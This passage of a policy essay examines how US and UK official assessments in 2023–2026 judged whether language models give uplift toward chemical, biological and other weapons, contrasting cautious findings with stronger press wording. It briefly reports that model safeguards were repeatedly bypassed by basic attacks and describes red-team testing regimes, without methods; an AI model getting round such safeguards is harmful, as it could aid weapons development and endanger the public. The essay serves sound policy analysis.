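Until the Commerce Department wrote its own rules, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no evidence for either number. Both thresholds, like the figures in Amodei's forecast, measure what goes into a model rather than what someone can do with it.

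The definition of a worrying model in Biden's order also covers models that come with safeguards. RAND had tested models with their safeguards on, so even a much larger experiment of the same kind could not have shown that a model fell outside the definition.

Biden's instructions to the agencies were less precise than the definition. He told DHS to evaluate models' "capabilities to present CBRN threats" and told the Energy Department to build tools for detecting output that might represent a threat. Neither instruction included a comparison with the internet or a textbook, so an agency could have met every deadline in the table without measuring uplift.

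### The DHS report

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced on 29 April 2024, the Monday after the deadline, that it had submitted its report to the president. It credited "extensive collaboration" across government, universities and industry (Department of Homeland Security, 2024). According to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), the contributors came from DHS, the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, academia and outside firms that test models. DHS released a fact sheet in April and the full 24-page report in June. The full report came out on 21 June according to MeriTalk, but on 24 June according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

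The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote that AI tools "may lead to significant changes" in threats to the country over time, including how likely a CBRN attack was to succeed. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office reasoned that publicly available tools could lower the barrier for people seeking information about chemical and biological weapons. Access to a laboratory was still an obstacle, but the office worried that laboratories customers operate remotely could reduce it.

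The office also wrote that "known limitations" in American rules on biological and chemical security, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, intended or not. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, gave Nover the example of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, security rules for chemical plants that Congress had let lapse in July 2023. She said it would be great to have them "on the books". Restoring them would make it harder to steal chemicals, whether or not chatbots help anyone make weapons.

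Axios' *DHS* reports that some of the chemical and biological models then in use had high failure rates, produced made-up information and relied on doubtful data, a finding most headlines left out. The DHS office expected further development to make the models more accurate. Axios added that some AI experts thought certain errors might be harder to fix than others, or even central to how the models work.

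People stated the conclusion with more certainty as they repeated it. DHS wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks" by improving attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct" CBRN attacks. Barr (2024) reported for ABC News, in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, that AI "will make it easier". Callahan herself told Nover, "AI is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors." Someone who saw only the ABC story would have thought the department had established what it had described only as a possibility.

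Callahan's interview with Nover is probably the best guide to what the office believed. Callahan gave two reasons for concentrating on chemical and biological threats, although Biden had also asked about radiological and nuclear ones. The first was that AI had advanced further in chemistry and biology, and some models already contained chemical and biological formulas. The second was that the Energy Department, which specialises in radiological and nuclear threats, was writing a separate classified report. She called any threat from weapons of mass destruction "low probability, but high impact".

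She also said that studying AI more closely had made her "more sanguine". She said the technology was at an early stage, developers were cooperating, and physically making a weapon "remains hard". Her office wanted to give developers guidance that would stop an attacker at one of the many steps between an idea and an attack. Her view was much calmer than the news coverage and close to what the sceptics were saying about materials and skill.

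Most of the recommendations would make sense even if language models gave weapon makers little help. The office suggested keeping some sensitive biological and chemical data out of public training material, checking who uses high-risk tools, and protecting people who report a dangerous mistake. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes a plan to standardise language model testing, with set questions and "thresholds for unacceptably dangerous responses". Government-run training for testers, with background checks or security clearances, would address what the office called "inconsistent access" to experts.

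A set of questions with a pass mark would have been more systematic than most of the red-teaming in 2023, but, like Gryphon's lists of questions, it measures a model's answers. Nextgov, FedScoop and Axios mention no measurement of uplift in their accounts of the DHS report, although RAND and OpenAI had published their experiments three months before the department submitted it. Callahan told FedScoop that the AI companies all wanted to do a good job on safety but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job", and her own office seems to have been similarly unsure.

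People also disagreed about what the report meant for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Axios presented it as supporting national security officials who wanted such models restricted. Callahan said open models "wasn't the focus of the report" and that she cared more about what data a model contained. She did not want new laws straight away, preferring to start with existing measures, such as export controls and the companies' voluntary commitments, and look for gaps later.

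### Britain's progress reports and risk papers

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce published two progress reports in 2023, and neither contains a finding about weapons. In September, it wrote that an AI system that became more capable at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". It repeated the warning on 30 October. By then, it had tripled its research team's experience to 150 years and had 11 partner organisations, including RAND and Gryphon. It expected a few companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024.

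In its October report, the Taskforce promised to present initial research results at the AI Safety Summit through ten-minute demonstrations on four subjects, including misuse. Hogarth hoped they would "raise awareness" and expected them to be the most compelling that any government had given. Demonstrations of that length could show ministers something alarming, but they were far too short to explain a baseline. In 2023 the Taskforce was still building the capacity to measure uplift and had mostly plans to report.

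The UK government's judgement about weapons appeared in one of three papers that it published just before the summit. The government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists all three and credits only *Future Risks of Frontier AI* to the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* sets out scenarios for 2030, based on conversations with experts and desk research between April and September 2023. The scenarios help ministers prepare for several possible futures without predicting which one to expect. Each page carries a warning that the paper is not government policy.

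The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It is more useful here because it drew on intelligence assessments and came with a scale that converts words into probabilities. The table applies that scale to the paper's judgements most relevant to weapons.

| Judgement | Wording | Probability on the scale |
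|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
| Dependence on physical supply chains will still impede the use of AI for sophisticated physical attacks | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
| By 2025, AI will accelerate some related fields, such as biotechnology | "realistic possibility" | 40–50% |
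| Any added risk from that acceleration will come after 2025 | "likely" | 55–75% |
| AI helps violent groups or individuals gather knowledge for physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones | "can" | None |
| AI speeds up the decline of the other barriers, such as the need for equipment and tacit knowledge | "could" | None |

The two judgements closest to uplift have no probability attached. The "almost certainly" in the first row refers to attacks of every kind, not to chemical weapons in particular, and the government thought that digital crimes such as fraud and hacking were the most likely and would do the most harm. In the second row, the government was equally sure that physical obstacles to chemical weapons would remain.

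*Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government discussion paper that accompanied this one, called the safety testing of advanced models "ad-hoc, with no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices". It acknowledged that determined users had repeatedly got around the safeguards and that government had little capacity to check models independently. If so, the intelligence assessment can't have been based mainly on tests of models. It may have been based on secret reporting about what criminals and terrorists were doing, which the public can't evaluate.

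At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Diplomats negotiated the text so that governments with very different interests could all sign it, so it shows which concerns those governments were willing to state publicly together. The signatories also agreed to an international review of the scientific evidence, which was probably the declaration's most useful result for anyone trying to estimate uplift.

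### Where the documents agree and differ

| Document | Weapons | Who might use AI | Time horizon | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department advisory board, October 2023 | Chemical and biological, with nuclear mostly as something to detect | States, with others less clear | "Uncertain" | Judgement of independent experts | AI is likely to lower barriers |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | All CBRN, especially biological | Non-experts and non-state actors | None | None cited for uplift | Companies should report and agencies should investigate |
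| DHS, April 2024 | Mainly chemical and biological | Malign actors of all kinds | "Over time" | Consultation with agencies, AI companies, academics and testers | AI could lower barriers and may create new risks |
| British Taskforce, September and October 2023 | Biological | Not stated | Future models, some expected in early 2024 | Research under way, no results | More capable models could increase the threat |
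| British paper on generative AI, October 2023 | Chemical, biological and radiological | Violent non-state actors | To 2025 | Research, expert opinion, public sources and intelligence | AI can help people gather knowledge, but physical barriers remain |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology in general | Anyone, on purpose or by accident | None | None cited | Serious or catastrophic harm is possible |

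DHS and the British government both thought that AI would help people get information and that physical obstacles would remain. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be, because officials in both governments heard from some of the same people.

The documents differ most over nuclear weapons. The State Department's advisers saw AI mainly as a way to detect a secret programme. DHS left the subject to the Energy Department's classified report, and the British government listed chemical, biological and radiological weapons but not nuclear ones. The public therefore has no official judgement from 2023 on whether a language model would help a state with enrichment or weapon design. The lack of a public judgement is not evidence that the risk is low, because the most relevant report was classified.

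The assessments cover explosives even less, although these were the only weapons for which the FBI had said that people successfully got instructions from a model. Biden asked about CBRN weapons, and DHS answered that question. The British reference to "physical attacks" presumably includes bombs but does not single them out. Officials may have been right to concentrate on the weapons that could kill the most people, but they had the least evidence of actual use for those weapons.

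The State Department's advisory board used the strongest wording, writing that AI was "likely" to lower barriers. At the time, the public evidence consisted mainly of GPT-4's system card, the MIT classroom exercise, Amodei's testimony and RAND's preliminary report, none of which had measured uplift. The board's conclusion was defensible as a forecast about AI of all kinds over an unspecified period, but it went further than the published evidence about the language models of 2023.

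### Was precaution presented as a finding?

On 29 November 2023, two weeks after the State Department released its advisers' report, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a meeting on AI and biology. In a note to its report on the meeting, the centre, which takes biological threats very seriously, wrote that the risk was trending upwards but that it was "still unclear" how far general-purpose models would help lower the barriers to bioweapons (Center for Health Security, 2023). It wanted the government to keep assessing the threat so that regulation would not needlessly slow the beneficial uses of AI.

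Sceptics objected that official documents treated lower barriers as something to expect, even though biosecurity specialists couldn't say how much models helped. Once a government has written that AI lowers the barrier to biological weapons, other officials can cite that statement and forget that it began as a worry about the future. Callahan's "is going to" and ABC's "will" show how quickly this can happen.

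False alarms also do harm. The British government warned that "disproportionate public anxiety" could put some of the benefits of AI out of reach. A rule that keeps data on dangerous organisms out of training material may also stop a model from helping someone develop a vaccine. And there are only a few biosecurity officials, so time spent on chatbots leaves them less for the lapsed rules for chemical plants.

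The reply is that a government often can't afford to wait. Take GovAI's estimate that, under certain assumptions, AI could cause about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year from attacks by individuals. Suppose an official in January 2024 thought there was only a 5% chance that those assumptions would soon hold. Suppose also that some precaution would prevent half the deaths, and that a proper trial would take two years. The expected cost of delaying the precaution until the trial had finished would be

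0.05 × 12,000 × 0.5 × 2 = 600 deaths.

Screening orders of synthetic DNA is probably a precaution worth adopting at once. It is much less obvious whether to ban the publication of large models, because the official would have to weigh those 600 deaths against everything the models might have been used for.

Sceptics can fairly object that this kind of sum justifies almost anything. If the disaster is big enough, even a probability of 0.1% produces a frightening number, and nobody can show that 0.1% is wrong. The remedy is to do the sum but also examine how evidence would change the estimate and how burdensome the precaution would be.

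The case for acting early is stronger because some mistakes are permanent and proof was a long way off. The British discussion paper pointed out that a company can withdraw access to a model it runs itself, but an openly released model stays available to anyone who has a copy. Even the largest laboratory trial, whose results came out in 2026, left the question open, so a government that had waited for proof would still not have had it more than two years later.

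The sceptics have the better argument about wording, but not about whether to take cheap precautions. The documents could have satisfied both sides by saying that nobody knew how large the uplift was and that certain measures were worth taking anyway. The Center for Health Security said roughly this in a single note. Officials who said so explicitly would also have had to say what evidence would make them drop or tighten the measures. The published judgements give no such test for uplift.

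### What later assessments found

Britain was the first of the two governments to publish its own test results. In April 2024, its AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) tested publicly available models on chemistry and biology, among other subjects. In the institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth wrote that in some domains models could supply knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses, while in others they struggled. The safeguards were vulnerable to even basic attacks. These results support the government's 2023 statement that safeguards varied in quality, but the institute tested only models and not people, so the results don't measure uplift.

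Hogarth said many of the concerns at the time were about AI as "a more advanced, uncensored version of search". He thought AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, might change the kind of risk by helping an attacker act in the real world. The institute planned to study how much uplift agents could give in cybercrime, chemistry and biology. The 2023 assessments were mostly about what a model could tell someone, so they left a gap on agents.

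By December 2025, the AI Security Institute was comparing models with people who had doctorates. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a comparison on writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology, a much harder test than the written questions of 2023. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a model may be of little use to a beginner even if it writes better protocols than a scientist does.

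In March 2025, the National Academies delivered the study that Biden had ordered, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. It was mainly about biological design tools, as the order had specified, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the warnings about chatbots. The committee found that existing tools could help design relatively simple things such as toxins, but that none could design an entirely new virus, partly because the necessary data didn't exist. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI models had designed working viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers had started from a known virus, so their result didn't strictly contradict the committee's finding, but it made that finding less reassuring.

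The researchers were experts with a well-equipped laboratory, so this result fits any claim about beginners less well than it fits the State Department board's expectation that AI would speed up the search for new biological candidates.

The review that countries agreed to at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*. An update in November 2025 covered safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their output, but says it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists biological weapons, deepfakes and cyberattacks among the concerns in the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries support the report, but Britain's institute runs its secretariat and published the 2026 edition, so the report is not a fully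 independent check on the institute's work.

AI companies made the most consequential judgements of 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules in May, it said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for CBRN risk, though it had not determined that it had. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies described their decisions as precautionary.

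The official documents of 2023 and 2024 lacked this wording. It makes clear that the companies acted because the models had become too good at their tests for the results to settle the matter, not because anyone had watched a novice succeed. It also allows a company to change course, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5. The weakness of the arrangement is that each company sets its own threshold, runs the tests and decides what to publish.

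The older predictions have mostly proved correct, partly because they were so cautious. DHS expected models to become more accurate, and they did. By 2025, AI had also made information easier for novices to get, but it is much less clear whether it had made a working weapon easier to build.

The British judgement that physical supply chains would remain an obstacle until 2025 also looks right, since no completed chemical or biological attack with a chatbot's help became public in that period. But the absence of such attacks is weak evidence. The database that Mouton and colleagues cite implies about 0.7 biological attacks a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing no attacks in the 18 months the judgement covered would be 35%. If AI had raised the rate by half, the chance would still be 21%.

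### The order's revocation and its replacement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed another order telling officials to review what agencies had done under the old one and to write an AI action plan within 180 days. His stated reason was that Biden's policies were barriers to American innovation. He did not claim that new evidence showed the CBRN risk was small, so the revocation has no bearing on whether the earlier assessments were right.

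It did remove the legal basis for requiring companies to tell the government about their tests for biological weapons. The new administration was still concerned about the risk, and the action plan it published in July 2025 called for testing whether advanced models could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The list now included explosives, which the FBI had mentioned to reporters two years earlier. The plan also said that institutions with federal research funding should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

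The newest American measure focuses less on these weapons. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the benchmarks that agencies must develop are for hacking and other cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as primarily about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

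Government testers could still use the 30-day window to examine chemistry and biology, but only through written questions and expert probing. The window is too short to repeat either RAND's experiment, in which teams took seven weeks to plan an attack on paper, or the laboratory trial, in which novices had eight weeks at the bench.
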